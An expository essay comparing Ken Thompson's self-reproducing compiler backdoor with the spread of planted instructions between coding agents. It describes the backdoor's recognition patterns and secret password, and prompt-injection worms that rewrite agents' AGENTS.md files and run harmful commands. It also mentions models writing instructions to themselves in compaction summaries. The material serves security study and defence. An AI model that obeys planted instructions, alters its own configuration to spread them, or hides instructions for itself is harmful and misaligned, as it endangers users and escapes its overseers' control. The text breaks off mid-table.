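# Self-reproducing compiler and build-chain backdoors as a model for how harmful instructions spread between coding agents

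## Toolchains, coding agents and the comparison between them

A self-reproducing compiler backdoor is a hidden function in a compiler, the program that turns source code into software a computer can run. The function inserts a weakness into another program that the compiler builds, and it inserts a copy of itself into each new version of the compiler. Ken Thompson, a co-creator of the Unix operating system, described such a backdoor in his 1984 lecture *Reflections on Trusting Trust*, and security researchers still call the technique a trusting-trust attack. Reading the compiler's source code does not reveal the backdoor, because it exists only in the compiled program. In 2024, somebody inserted a backdoor into XZ Utils, a compression library, through files that reviewers did not read.

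Coding agents now do much programming work. A coding agent is a language model inside a program that lets it read files, write code and run commands. Agents often start from code, notes or project rules that earlier agents wrote. If this text contains a harmful instruction, or just a bad habit, it might spread from agent to agent much as Thompson's backdoor spread from compiler to compiler, and the people who review the code might never see it. Whether the two cases are alike depends on how each kind of tool is made and what input it takes.

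### Source, binary and self-hosting compilers

Programmers write source code, which is text in a language such as C or Rust that a trained person can read. A processor cannot run source code, so a compiler translates it into a binary, a sequence of encoded machine instructions. The toolchain consists of the compiler and the tools around it, including the build scripts that call it with the right settings and the package repositories that deliver the result.

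The attack can also work through a build tool other than the compiler. *Trusting-Trust Attack against an Entire Linux Distribution through Binary Manipulation* (2026) describes a version that uses strip, a utility that removes unneeded data from finished binaries. The backdoor in strip persisted through the entire process of building a real Linux distribution from a small set of starting tools. It could also infect programs written in many languages, whereas a compromised C compiler can infect only those written in C.

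People now read source code but hardly ever read binaries. Dash (2026), in *Coding agents as the new compilers*, remembers older programmers who at first checked the assembly code (a readable form of machine instructions) that their tools produced, then stopped as they came to trust the tools. Dash thinks people may also stop reading the code that agents write. Teams would write specifications and tests, and nobody would inspect the code in between. Not reading compiler output is sensible, since checking every binary by eye would take far more effort than it saved. But reviewing the source is a reliable check on the binary only if the compiler has translated it faithfully.

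A compiler is itself a program that has to be compiled. Many compilers are self-hosting, meaning they are written in the language they compile. Thompson's example was the C compiler, which is written in C, so building it requires a working C compiler.

The Rust compiler is an example of this circle. The first version was written in OCaml, but the project abandoned it long ago. According to *What Bootstrapping does*, a chapter in the rustc-dev-guide, the handbook for people who work on the compiler, a modern version can now only be built with a slightly older one. The build script first downloads a binary of the current beta release, called the stage 0 compiler. In the guide's example, this is version 1.86, which compiles the source of version 1.87 into a stage 1 compiler. Stage 1 behaves as the new source prescribes, but the old compiler generated its machine code. Stage 1 therefore compiles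 the same source again to produce stage 2, which the project distributes. Developers can add a last check in which stage 2 builds the libraries again. The output should match the earlier one unless something is broken, but this check can't rule out a fault that the downloaded binary reproduces at every stage.

Let S(n) be the source of version n and B(n) its binary. Leaving the stages aside, B(n−1) produces B(n) by compiling S(n). B(n−1) was itself produced by B(n−2) from S(n−1), and so on back to some first binary. A reviewer who has read all of S(n) has therefore read only one of the two things that determined B(n). The other is B(n−1), which depends on a long series of earlier versions, and the earliest source in that series may now interest only historians.

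### What a coding agent reads and what it leaves behind

*Promises, Perils, and (Timely) Heuristics for Mining Coding Agent Activity* (Robbes, Matricon and colleagues, 2026) defines an agent as a language model that runs in a loop towards a goal, with tools that give it access to its surroundings. A program around the model, called the harness, runs the loop. It sends the task to the model and checks the reply for a request to use a tool, such as running a test. It carries out the request, after asking the user's permission if the action is sensitive, then sends the whole exchange back to the model with the result added. The loop stops when the model replies that the task is complete.

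The model keeps no memory between sessions, so anything it needs to know about a project must be in its context window, the text it can take into account at one time. *Unrolling the Codex agent loop* (Bolin, 2026) describes what the harness for Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, puts there before work begins. The first prompt starts with OpenAI's built-in instructions and a list of the available tools. It then has a message listing the folders the agent may change and the commands that need the user's consent, followed by any instructions from the user's configuration, further "user instructions" that the harness gathers from several files, and a note on the working directory. The user's request comes last. Each item has a role that determines how much weight it gets, and the gathered instructions have the same role as the request.

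Instruction files supply a large part of that gathered text. An instruction file is an ordinary text file in a repository, the shared store of a project's code and its history. It usually has a fixed name such as AGENTS.md or CLAUDE.md. Typical entries give the command that runs the tests or forbid changes to certain folders. Codex reads these files before it does any work, according to OpenAI's *Custom instructions with AGENTS.md*. It first takes a personal file from the user's settings, then at most one file from each folder on the path from the top of the project to the folder where it starts. It joins the files in that order, up to a default limit of 32 KiB. Codex repeats this process at every run, so an edit takes effect the next time the agent starts.

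Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, works in a similar way. Anthropic's documentation cautions that the model receives such files as context and tries to follow them, but is not guaranteed to do so. A rule that must always hold belongs in the harness's settings, which apply whatever the model does.

Both people and agents write instruction files. A command in Claude Code drafts a CLAUDE.md from the code it finds and incorporates the relevant parts of instruction files that developers wrote for rival tools. Claude Code also writes notes for later sessions about things like the user's corrections and work in progress. Anthropic calls this feature auto memory, and it is on by default in local sessions. The first part of the notes' index, up to 200 lines or 25 KB, loads at the start of every conversation in that project, and the notes remain until the user or the agent changes or deletes them.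 The notes stay on one machine, while a CLAUDE.md in the repository reaches everyone who works on the project.

An agent does the rest of its reading as it works, searching the repository and opening whatever seems relevant, including comments and documentation. Any of this text can affect what it does next. An attacker can exploit this through prompt injection, which means placing text where a model will read it in the hope that the model will follow it as an instruction. *Beyond source code* (Quintero and Kapellmann Zafra, 2026), an article from Google's security staff, sorts the files that deserve suspicion by whether they execute something, instruct the agent, connect it to outside services or extend the editor around it. The article points out that an agent may act on instructions that the developer has never looked at.

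Bolin observes that an agent's main product is often the code it writes or edits on the user's machine, rather than its final message. Much of that work enters the repository as commits (recorded changes) and pull requests (proposals to merge a change). When Robbes and colleagues searched GitHub, the largest host of open-source code, on October 20, 2025, they got about 2.7 million matches for commits with one of Claude Code's addresses as author or co-author. They also found roughly 110,000 CLAUDE.md files and 37,500 AGENTS.md files. The next agent to open one of these repositories starts from the code and files already there. Each round of copying, from one agent's output to another agent's input or from one compiler to the next, counts as a generation.

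### How common instruction files are

Shanto, Islam and colleagues (2026) give the fullest figures in *Toward an Evidence-Based Template for Agent Instruction Files*. They started from AIDev, a collection of 932,791 pull requests that coding agents had submitted to 116,211 open-source repositories. They split the repositories at the median number of GitHub stars, a rough measure of popularity, drew 500 at random from each half, and searched these 1,000 for four kinds of instruction file. Of the 3,387 files they found, 1,677 were AGENTS.md, which several companies' agents can read, 1,107 were CLAUDE.md, 538 were instructions for GitHub Copilot, and 65 were rules for the Cursor editor. The Cursor count is probably too low, because they searched only for files named .cursorrules and Cursor also reads rules from a separate folder.

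Among projects that had already received work from an agent, 66.2% of the more popular repositories and 50.2% of the less popular ones had at least one instruction file. These shares are weak evidence about GitHub as a whole, where Robbes and colleagues estimated that 15 to 20% of projects had any agent use in 2025.

Among repositories with any instruction file, 42.2% of the popular group and 21.6% of the other group had two or more formats, most often AGENTS.md together with CLAUDE.md. Dawarich, an application that records a user's location history, has both. Its AGENTS.md specifies one tool for checking JavaScript formatting and its CLAUDE.md specifies another, so two agents working on the project receive different rules. To see how common this is, Shanto and colleagues compared 386 pairs of sections on the same topic from different files in the same repository. In 62 pairs (16.1%), an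 agent that followed one section would have behaved differently from an agent that followed the other. These differences are not necessarily all mistakes, since half of the 386 pairs belonged to different folders or components, which may have good reasons to differ. The researchers found no pair in which following one section made it impossible to follow the other.

How the files change matters more for persistence, but the evidence is thinner, covering 448 files from 283 of the repositories, with a history of 943 pull requests. The median file had one author and two recorded changes, and 40.4% of the files had only one recorded change. When people or agents edited the files, they mostly added to them. Of 5,396 changes to section headings, 4,297 were additions, and additions outnumbered deletions in all 16 topics that the researchers tracked. The circumstances of an edit varied by format.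 About half of the changes to AGENTS.md (52.5%) involved no change to the code and no recent failure by an agent. Developers usually changed CLAUDE.md in the same pull request as code (65.2%), while 48.2% of the changes to Copilot instructions followed an agent's pull request that had failed or drawn heavy review.

These instruction files seem to grow through gradual additions, and few people seem to maintain them, so a line added to one has a fair chance of staying there for some time. The evidence doesn't support a stronger conclusion. A file with one recorded change may simply be new, and AIDev collects agents' pull requests, so the count excludes edits that developers committed directly. If these 943 pull requests came from agents, as AIDev's design implies, then agents were already proposing changes to the instructions that later agents would load.

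### The comparison as an argument

Writers who liken coding agents to Thompson's compiler seldom spell the reasoning out. Put in order, it has four premises:

1. The tool helps to make its own successor.
2. A fault in the tool can pass to the successor without showing in what people review.
3. People trust the successor because they trusted its predecessor.
4. So cleaning what people review does not remove the fault.

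One compromise can last indefinitely without being noticed. "Compromise" here means any change that makes a trusted tool do harm, whether an attacker planted it or someone made it by mistake.

In the compiler case, the old binary builds the new one, and people review the source, but the fault is in the binary. Users accept the new release because the last one gave them no trouble. A maintainer who removes everything suspicious from the source must still compile it with the compromised binary. The fourth premise therefore depends on the first two, and the third explains why nobody breaks the chain.

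For coding agents, "successor" can mean several things. In daily use it is the next session in the same repository, which starts from the files the last session left and may use another company's model. It can also be the next version of the agent's own software. Roesner and Kohno (2026) note in *Reflections on Trusting Trust, Revisited* that Claude Code writes a substantial part of its own later versions, though people review the result. A successor can also be a new model that developers make by training an existing one further. "What people review" can likewise mean only a proposed code change, or it can include the instruction files and the agent's saved notes.

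"Indefinitely" is also a strong requirement. Thompson's backdoor copies itself exactly each time, so it can persist through any number of generations. Suppose instead that a fault has a 90% chance of passing to each new generation, independently each time. Its chance of surviving twenty generations along a single line of descent is 0.9 to the twentieth power, or about 12%. Such a fault may do much damage before it dies out, and it may last longer if it spreads along many lines at once, but it lacks the permanence that made Thompson's backdoor so alarming.

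Writers have applied the comparison in different ways. The novelist Charlie Stross applied it to prompts, remarking that Thompson's hack was a lot like prompt injection because in both the right input triggers an unexpected output through steps the programmer cannot see. The computer scientist Barath Raghavan and the security writer Bruce Schneier applied it chiefly to model weights, the numbers that training adjusts. In *Agentic AI's OODA Loop Problem* (2025), they argue that each phase of training builds on earlier compromises, and they extend the point to the summaries and stored text that agents carry forward. The security researchers Franziska Roesner and Tadayoshi Kohno took the most literal case, agents that rewrite themselves. They tested whether an attacker who controls only the exercises such an agent uses to measure itself can corrupt its later versions.

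## Thompson's compiler backdoor and how it reproduces itself

All three comparisons start from the program that Thompson described in his Turing Award lecture in October 1983, which was published in August 1984 as *Reflections on Trusting Trust*. Over three pages, Thompson builds the backdoor in three steps. He begins with a program that prints its own source code, then describes a compiler whose binary contains a fact missing from its source, and finally combines the two.

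### A program that prints itself

Thompson recalled that when he was in college, students competed to write the shortest program that prints an exact copy of its own source. Programmers now call such a program a quine. A print instruction followed by the text in quotation marks isn't enough, because the program is always longer than the text it prints. Adding the missing part to the quoted text also makes the program longer.

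The way out is to store the text once and use it twice. Cox (2023), in *Running the "Reflections on Trusting Trust" Compiler*, gives this one-line example in the language Python:

```
s='s=%r;print(s%%s)';print(s%s)
```

The part before the second semicolon stores a text under the name `s`. This text is a copy of the whole program, except that `%r` marks the place where the text itself belongs. The final instruction prints the text, replacing `%r` with the same text in quotation marks and the doubled percent sign with a single one. The output is identical to the line above.

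Thompson's example is in C and much longer, but the principle is the same. The program holds its own body as a list of characters, which it prints once as data and once as program text. Thompson noted that a program of this kind is easy for another program to write and can carry any amount of "excess baggage", which it copies along with the rest. The baggage is only a comment in the lecture's example, but in the backdoor it is the code that does the harm.

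### A fact that only the binary contains

C programmers type `\n` to put a new line in text, because the new-line character has no visible symbol. The compiler must turn these two characters into the right number, normally 10. Thompson's simplified excerpt from the compiler's source does this circularly, returning `'\n'` if the character after the backslash is `n`. The excerpt can leave out the number 10 because the older compiler binary that compiles this line already contains it.

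Thompson used `\v`, the vertical tab, to show how such a fact gets into the binary in the first place:

1. A programmer adds a line to the compiler's source that gives `'\v'` as the result. The existing binary rejects it, since `\v` is not yet legal C.
2. The programmer writes the number 11 instead, which is the code for a vertical tab. The existing binary accepts this, and the programmer installs the new binary that comes out.
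3. The programmer replaces 11 with `'\v'`. The new binary accepts the line and produces another binary that contains 11.

From then on, each compiler gets the number from the compiler before it, and the current source no longer contains the number. Thompson said this was as close to a "learning" program as he had seen.

The circular line is better source code because it doesn't tie the compiler to one set of character codes, and nothing about it is malicious. But the example establishes the second premise of the comparison, that a fault can pass to the successor unseen. If the programmer had typed 12 by mistake in the middle step, the final source would look the same, and every later compiler would turn `\v` into the wrong character until somebody noticed it in a program's output and traced it back.

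### A compiler that recognises two programs

Thompson's target was login, the Unix program that checks a user's password. He changed the compiler so that it looked for a pattern from login's source. When it found the pattern, it produced a login program that accepted either the user's real password or one that Thompson had chosen. Even a casual reader of the compiler's source would have noticed this, so he added another pattern, which matched the compiler itself. In outline, the altered compiler works like this:

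```
compile(source):
    if source matches the login program:
        add code that accepts a secret password
    if source matches the compiler:
        add both of these tests and the code that copies them
    translate source into a binary
```

The copying code is a self-printing program that copies the two tests along with itself. It has to be self-printing because the tests will soon not be in any source file, so the compiler will have to reproduce them from its own binary.

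To install the backdoor, the attacker follows the vertical-tab procedure. They compile the altered source once with a clean compiler, install the result as the official compiler, and restore the clean source. In the table, S is the clean source, S\* the altered source, B the clean binary and B\* the backdoored one.

| Generation | Source | Compiler used | Resulting binary | Behaviour of that binary |
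|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | S | an earlier clean compiler | B | Translates every program faithfully |
| 1 | S\* | B | B\* | Adds the secret password to login, and the backdoor to any new compiler |
| 2 | S | B\* from generation 1 | B\* | The same as generation 1 |
| 3 | S | B\* from generation 2 | B\* | The same as generation 1 |

A maintainer who suspects the generation 2 compiler and recompiles S with it gets generation 3. Write c(s, b) for the binary that comes from compiling source s with compiler b. Then c(S, B) = B, but also c(S, B\*) = B\*. Compiling S reproduces whichever binary the maintainer already had, so no number of recompilations leads from B\* back to B. A final check that the compiler's output has stopped changing, like the optional one for Rust, cannot detect the backdoor either, because B\* passes it just as B does.

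### From an Air Force report to a working program

Thompson did not invent the attack. He had read about it in an Air Force document whose title he could no longer find, and he asked for help identifying it. The document was *Multics Security Evaluation Vulnerability Analysis* by Karger and Schell (1974), two Air Force officers who had studied the security of Multics, an operating system from which Unix took many ideas. They had planted backdoors, which they called trap doors, in the system's binary code. These trap doors did not appear in the program listings, but each one disappeared when somebody recompiled the routine that contained it. Karger and Schell had to move one of theirs to another routine because the original routine was due for recompilation.

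A trap door in the compiler would not have this weakness. The compiler for PL/I, the language of most of the Multics core, was itself written in PL/I, so the trap door could reinsert itself each time someone recompiled the compiler. Karger and Schell described this without building it. They thought it would need detailed knowledge of the compiler's design and would cost perhaps five times as much as the attacks they had carried out. That was still cheap, since the trap door they did plant took an estimated 18 hours of work and $80 of computer time. According to *Thirty Years Later* (Karger and Schell, 2002), they sent Thompson a new copy of their report after the lecture, and he corrected the citation in a reprint.

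Some Unix programmers thought the story of a working version was a hoax. A month before the lecture, Muuss (1983), in *Need trojan horse info*, called it "a clever ruse" and doubted that anyone would go to such trouble for a joke. But Dennis Ritchie, who created Unix with Thompson, had already confirmed it in *Joy of reproduction* (Ritchie, 1982). He said that they had installed the backdoor on another computer system at Bell Labs, where both men worked, and that it had lasted there for several months. He promised that no version of Unix sent to users had ever contained it.

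The victims were the Programmer's Workbench group, or PWB, a Bell Labs team with its own Unix systems. In *Thompson trojan put into practice*, a discussion on a Unix history mailing list, McIlroy (2021) wrote that a "vigilant person" at PWB noticed an experimental compiler on the research group's machine and took a copy. Thompson (2021) replied that PWB recompiled the compiler and found it one byte larger, then recompiled it and found another extra byte, which he attributed to his own bug. He said they kept experimenting until they broke the self-copying part, and he was not sure they ever understood what was going on.

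People on the affected side remember more detective work. Mashey, a user of one of the affected systems, wrote in *Joy of Reproduction* (1982) that the clue was a name in the binary's list of functions that never appeared in the source. Mashey thought they would never have found the backdoor if Thompson hadn't put the extra code in a separate function. Linderman (2021) remembered a colleague, Larry Wehr, listing the names in the binary, possibly because of the extra byte. In Ritchie's version, the backdoor disappeared when someone copied in a binary from another system.

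These accounts are partly compatible, since PWB could have examined the file because it kept growing and then found the stray name. They differ on whether PWB understood what it had found. Mashey's message deserves more weight on this point than Thompson's, because Mashey was there and wrote his about seven years after the event, rather than 46. He implied that his colleagues worked it out, with help from files that Thompson had left on the research machine. In every account, the clues were in the binary, in either its size or its list of names.

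### The original code

In March 2023 Thompson told an audience that he still had the code and had been waiting since the lecture for somebody to ask. Cox, a programmer who works on the Go language, asked him for it that September and published it with line-by-line notes a month later. A copy was also on old tapes of Ritchie's that the curator of a Unix archive had posted in July, but nobody had noticed it. The dates stored in the file show that Thompson finished the code by June 1975.

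It consists of 99 lines of C and a 20-line script. Cox had always imagined something more elaborate, deep inside the compiler, that analysed the structure of the program being built. In fact the backdoor compares text as the compiler reads it, one line at a time. To find login it looks for this line:

```
namep = crypt(pwbuf);
```

The backdoor then adds code to the end of that line to accept the password "codenih" for any existing account. (The "nih" stands for "not invented here".) To find the compiler, it looks for three lines in order. The first is `av[4] = "-P";`, which is distinctive. The second is `while(getline()) {`, which many programs might contain, so the backdoor looks for it only after finding the first. There it adds a call to its checking routine, so that the new compiler will also check each line it reads. At the third line, `fflush(obuf);`, it adds a call to its copying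 routine, and it then appends its whole source to the compiler's text. A programmer could ask the compiler to show the prepared text instead of compiling it, which would have revealed the added lines, so the backdoor does nothing when it gets such a request.

Cox ran the code in an emulator of Unix from the mid-1970s. The clean compiler was 10,724 bytes long and the backdoored one 12,918, about a fifth larger. When the backdoored compiler compiled the clean compiler source, the result was again 12,918 bytes. It differed from the compiler that produced it in six bytes, because the binary contained the name of its source file and Cox had used two different names. After one more round of compilation, the new binary was identical to the one that produced it. Cox then installed the backdoored compiler, rebuilt both the compiler and login from clean source, and logged in as the system administrator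 with the password "codenih".

This version does not have the bug that exposed the backdoor at PWB. Thompson told Cox that the faulty version, which he had not kept, added an extra zero byte to a stored text at every copy. Cox also wrote a modern equivalent for the Go compiler, which makes a program that should print "hello, world" print "backdoored!" instead. Like the original, it survives a rebuild from clean source, so the method also works on a modern compiler. The original's small size suggests that Muuss, and to some extent Karger and Schell, overestimated the effort required.

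### What the mechanism needs

The code and its history point to four conditions for a backdoor of Thompson's kind:

1. It copies itself exactly.
2. It reliably recognises the programs it has to change.
3. The tool it inhabits builds that tool's own successor.
4. Users go on building with the old binary.

At PWB, the backdoor copied itself almost exactly, but added one extra byte at every generation. The byte did not affect how the backdoor worked, but it made the compiler grow even though its source had not changed. Errors matter most in the copying code, because a compiler with a broken copying routine may still insert the backdoor into login but will not pass it on to later compilers.

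The third condition was hard to escape at PWB because Ritchie was developing the language so quickly that an old compiler often could not compile the newest source. Mashey recalled that users therefore had to take the new source and the new binary together, which "helped the trap considerably". If Ritchie's account is right, the fourth condition failed when somebody brought in a binary from a different line of descent, which removed the backdoor. So the only known working example of Thompson's attack from that time lasted months.

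Two later attacks on programming tools are often mentioned alongside Thompson's: Induc, which affected the Delphi programming tool in 2009, and XcodeGhost, which affected Apple's Xcode in 2015. A blog post by the programmer jpluimers, *Ken Thompson* (2016), lists both as viruses that put Thompson's lecture into practice, but only Induc reproduced itself.

Induc altered a computer's Delphi installation so that every program built with it contained the virus. When somebody ran one of those programs on another computer with Delphi, the virus altered that installation too. It could therefore spread without Delphi ever compiling a new version of Delphi. Because Induc went into every program, it didn't need to recognise any particular source code and only had to find Delphi's files on the disk. It still depended on exact copying and on developers continuing to use the altered installation, which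 produced infected programs even from clean source. A fresh copy of Delphi solved the problem until the developer next ran an infected program.

XcodeGhost was a set of altered copies of Xcode, Apple's software for building iPhone apps, which developers downloaded from unofficial sources. The altered copies put malicious code into the apps they built, and some of those apps reached Apple's App Store. The infected apps could not infect other copies of Xcode, because the apps ran on phones and Xcode runs on Macs. Developers outside Apple also don't have Xcode's source code, so they could not have used an altered copy to build the next version of Xcode. Each new victim had to download an altered copy, and a developer could remove the malicious code from an app by rebuilding it with Apple's own version.

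XcodeGhost met only the last of the four conditions in full and still did damage, which supports Cox's remark that nobody needs Thompson's backdoor because easier attacks exist. Induc shows that the second and third conditions are specific to Thompson's design. A compromise can renew itself in a tool that never builds its own successor, as long as the tool's output can reach and alter other copies of the tool. In daily use, one coding agent's output becomes another agent's input, which is closer to how Induc spreads than to a compiler compiling itself.

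### The moral, and source code that changes

Thompson concluded that "you can't trust code that you did not totally create yourself." He argued that no amount of checking the source would protect a user from untrusted code. A backdoor could also be hidden in an assembler, a loader or processor microcode, he said, and the lower the level, the harder it would be to detect.

Taken literally, Thompson's moral rules out nearly all use of computers. *David A. Wheeler's Page on Fully Countering Trusting Trust through Diverse Double-Compiling* says that people must always trust others and that the real problem was having no independent way to check that a binary matches its source. Wheeler's test with a second compiler now provides that check.

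In practice, the backdoor may not last for ever, because it has to recognise source code that other people keep changing. Muuss made this point before the lecture. Sites often modified login and occasionally the part of the compiler that Thompson had attacked, and Muuss expected such changes to break whatever method the backdoor used to find where to insert its code.

The code that Cox published supports his claim. If a maintainer had reworded the line `av[4] = "-P";`, the backdoor would have failed to identify the compiler, and the next binary would have been clean without anyone knowing there had been a problem. Changing only `fflush(obuf);` would have been worse for the attacker, because the new compiler would have contained a call to `codenih` but not the routine itself, and the build would have stopped with an error naming the missing routine.

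McDermott (1988), of the US Naval Research Laboratory, based a defence on the objection. *A Technique for Removing an Important Class of Trojan Horses* proposes disguising the compiler's source before compiling it, or first compiling a simple temporary compiler of a different design. The backdoor would not recognise what it was compiling, so it would not insert itself. The defender would then use the resulting clean compiler to compile the real source.

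The disguise has to be thorough. A backdoor could look past scrambled names to the pattern of the language's keywords, to comments, or to a constant text such as the compiler's version number. It could even count error messages, if only one program on the system had 198 of them. McDermott considered three stronger replies that an attacker might make:

- The backdoor could try to recognise a compiler by what it does. No program can do this for every possible compiler, but many compilers come from standard construction tools that leave regular patterns. McDermott's answer was to write the temporary compiler by hand and split it into very small files, so that the backdoor never sees enough at once.
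- The backdoor could take over a necessary job, such as part of the support code that every compiled program needs to run. Removing it would then break the language. The defender would have to rebuild that support code under disguise as well.
- The backdoor could work with an ordinary virus in another program, each restoring the other if it disappeared. McDermott thought this the most effective reply. Both halves must still recognise the compiler's source, but the defender would now have to keep all source files disguised all the time.

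This defence assumes that the compiler's source is clean, which McDermott warned is hard to establish. He expected attackers to keep trying but to need more skill and more code. A larger backdoor has more room for errors and is easier to find.

The objection therefore limits how long Thompson's backdoor can last, even though it copies itself exactly. Once the attacker can no longer alter the compiler, the backdoor depends on a recogniser written for the source as it was at the time. If the recogniser looks for lines that nobody has reason to change, it may keep matching for many releases. But the first release it fails to match will produce a clean compiler or a visible error, and later releases won't carry the backdoor unless somebody goes back to an older binary.

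## Whether an instruction can copy itself from agent to agent

Thompson's compiler could copy its backdoor into each new version because people kept using the old compiler to build the new one. A sentence in a repository has no such mechanism to copy it. The first premise of the comparison is that the tool helps to make its own successor. For coding agents, the successor is whichever agent next works from something the last one wrote, so the premise depends on what agents do with the text they read.

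### The copying cycle

An instruction reproduces when it gets through four steps:

1. An agent loads a text that contains the instruction.
2. The agent acts on it.
3. In doing so, the agent writes the instruction, or something with the same effect, in a new place.
4. Another agent loads the text from there.

Most lines in an instruction file never reach the third step. A rule about which command runs the tests can guide a thousand sessions and still exist in only one copy, so deleting that copy removes it. A text reproduces only if following it includes writing it down again. Many software licences do this harmlessly by requiring anyone who copies the code to include the licence, so an agent that complies copies the licence into every project where it reuses the code.

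The copy in the third step can be exact or lossy. Git, the version-control system behind most repositories, stores a committed file byte for byte and gives the same bytes to everyone who downloads the repository. A web page or a published package also gives every reader the same text. In these cases the text is copied exactly, as Thompson's backdoor required, without the model having to reproduce it.

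When a model rewrites text instead of copying it exactly, it may shorten an instruction, soften it or leave it out. This can happen when an agent summarises its notes, drafts a new instruction file from an old one or explains a project to another agent. It can also happen during a long session, when the context window fills up and the harness has the model replace the earlier exchange with a summary, a process called compaction. The model may also add a new instruction as it rewrites. In 2026, the programmer Willison drew attention to an OpenAI report of models in training that had written instructions to themselves into compaction summaries.

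The cycle can occur without an attacker or even an instruction. Coding agents often imitate the code around them, and *Coding Agents Propagate Vulnerabilities in Code Bases* (2026) points out that a flaw in existing code can therefore become a template for new flaws. The experiments below, however, concern texts designed to spread.

### Survival and spread in numbers

Two calculations with invented numbers show why small differences in copying matter. The first, repeated from earlier, follows a single line of descent. An instruction with a 0.9 probability of surviving each rewrite has a probability of about 0.35 of surviving ten. If the probability per rewrite is 0.99, the probability of surviving ten is about 0.90. An exact copy avoids this loss, though the next agent may still ignore it.

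The second calculation allows the line to branch. Suppose that each carrier, meaning each agent that has taken up the instruction, puts it in 5 places where a new agent will read it, and that each reader takes it up with probability 0.15. The average number of successors is

```
R = 5 × 0.15 = 0.75
```

Each generation is then smaller on average than the one before. Counting the first carrier, the expected total is 1 + 0.75 + 0.75² + ... = 1 / (1 − 0.75) = 4, so the instruction dies out after about 4 carriers on average. If the probability of take-up is 0.3, R is 1.5 and the number of carriers can grow by half in each generation. Even then, if the five readers respond independently, an instruction that starts with one carrier has about a 32% chance of dying out early.

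*Mind Viruses* (Papadopoulos, Shah and colleagues, 2026) expresses the threshold as a number of contacts. If each reader takes up a text with probability p, the text tends to spread when each carrier meets more than 1/p other agents. That means at least seven agents when p is 0.15, and at least four when p is 0.3.

The probability that a real agent follows a planted instruction depends on its task. *Beyond the Payload* (2026) tested harmful files planted in repositories and found that the type of task a user requested changed the attack's success rate by a factor of up to 4.5. Agents that were running tests often followed the planted files without flagging them, because they treated the files as part of the project's infrastructure. The same text could therefore die out in one project and spread in another where only the users' requests differ.

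### Copying through an agent's own settings

Researchers had built self-copying prompts before coding agents were common. Two examples from 2024 are Prompt Infection, which passed directly between models in a connected system, and Morris II, which spread through email assistants. According to *Share-Borne AI Virus* (2026), the assistants in Morris II automatically stored incoming mail and retrieved parts of it when they drafted new messages. The storage system kept the text verbatim, so the model only had to copy the prompt into an outgoing message for it to reach the next assistant.

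In *AgentWorm*, first released in March 2026, Zhang, Wei and colleagues argue that Morris II never gained lasting control of an assistant and stopped spreading once the assistant no longer retrieved the stored message. They tested their own worm on OpenClaw, an open-source program for running personal agents that can execute commands and exchange messages. The worm changes AGENTS.md, the file that governs the agent. OpenClaw loads this file at the start of every session, much as Codex does, and by default lets the agent edit it.

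The researchers ran copies of OpenClaw on a private network. They compromised one agent by hand, then let it interact with a clean one. A trial counted as a success only if the clean agent wrote the text into its own configuration, carried out the planted command after a restart, and passed the text on during an ordinary conversation. The researchers tested each combination of three transmission routes and three kinds of harmful command 50 times on each of five models, for a total of 2,250 trials.

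The worm succeeded 63% of the time. Minimax-M2.5 was the most vulnerable model at 84%, followed by DeepSeek-V3.2 at 78%, GLM-5 and Nemotron-3-Super at 56% each, and Kimi-K2.5 at 40%. These rates are partly due to persistence, because the attacking agent could make up to three attempts of up to eight turns each. On the first attempt alone, the rates ranged from 22% for Kimi to 62% for Minimax.

The failures came at different points. In about 23% of trials the new agent never wrote the text into its configuration, often because it refused the request to edit that file. Kimi stored the text in 65% of trials but carried out the command in only 48%, because after the restart it rejected some commands it had earlier saved. Some agents that rejected the command still passed the text on, and Zhang and colleagues call these "asymptomatic carriers". When the researchers used OpenClaw's settings to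 block the commands altogether, no harmful command ran, but the text still copied itself at nearly the usual rate.

The study's best evidence on exact and lossy copying comes from its tests of chains of up to five steps. It ran 30 chains for each of three routes: an add-on package that one agent recommends to another, a link to a web page, and a message in which the agent itself writes out the text. The table compares the success rate per step in these chains with the share of single trials in which a clean agent stored the text. The single-trial figures are for Minimax-M2.5, the study's default model.

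| Route | What makes the copy | Stored in single trials | Success per step in chains | Mean chain length, out of 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Add-on package | The package store | 97% | 96% | 4.8 |
| Web page | The web server | 89% | 86% | 4.1 |
| Message | The model | 100% | 74% | 3.0 |

Minimax stored the text every time it came as a message from the first agent, which held a clean copy. In chains, messages became the least successful route, while the success of the two routes with exact copies hardly changed. Messages therefore seem to fail because of the retelling rather than because agents distrust them. Along the chain, Zhang and colleagues saw an order from a coordinator become a suggestion from a peer and the directions grow vaguer. If the success rates per step stayed constant, the text would survive ten steps about 66% of the time by the package route and about 5% by the message route.

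In all 90 further trials, the stored text was still in the configuration file after five restarts, and no agent removed it unprompted. This is exact copying again, since a restart reloads the file without rewriting it.

The researchers used these rates to estimate how an outbreak would grow. They assumed that each agent meets five others per round, which gives R = 5 × 0.84 = 4.2 for Minimax and 5 × 0.40 = 2.0 for Kimi. They projected that about 95% of a population of 40,000 Kimi-based agents would end up carrying the worm, even if people cleaned 5% of the carriers in each round. These projections are less reliable than the trial results. R for Kimi would be 1.1 with the first-attempt rates, barely above the threshold of 1. The test network also had no human users or other traffic. Zhang and colleagues expect the worm to spread more slowly and succeed less often at each step in real channels,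 where people might notice a strange request.

The worm depends completely on the agent's ability to change its own settings. OpenClaw has an optional sandbox that runs the agent's tools in a temporary container and discards any configuration changes when the session ends. With the sandbox on, the worm's text never reached the next session, and no trial succeeded. None of the 82 public configuration files the team could analyse had the sandbox switched on.

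### Copying through documents and memory

In *AgentWorm*, agents talk to each other. Coding agents on different teams usually don't, but they do read files that other people's agents helped to write. *Share-Borne AI Virus*, released in September 2026, tests that situation. It simulated 36 groups of 3 to 12 people across six settings, one of which was software engineering. Each person had a personal assistant running in OpenClaw, with a private memory and no way to contact the other assistants. The assistants acted only when their users asked them to read, write or edit a file, and the users passed files around as they worked.

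A hidden instruction started in one document. To spread, it had to pass into an assistant's memory, then into a new document written for an unrelated purpose, and then into another assistant's memory. The instruction contained a goal, which ranged from a harmless false preference to running software of the attacker's choice, and directions for remembering the goal and passing it on.

In the main experiment, the attacker ran an outside service that helped with the copying. The assistant had to remember to send each new document to the service, which inserted a copy of the full text. The table gives the results for four models. A hop is one transmission, and hop 1 is when the original document infects the first assistant. The last column estimates the chance that a chain continues from one hop to the next, after correcting for simulations that ended while the chain was still going.

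| Model | Assistants that stored the goal | Runs that reached hop 4 | Chance of continuing at each hop |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 38% | 24% | 0.71 |
| Kimi-K2.6 | 47% | 44% | 0.84 |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 85% | 61% | 0.93 |
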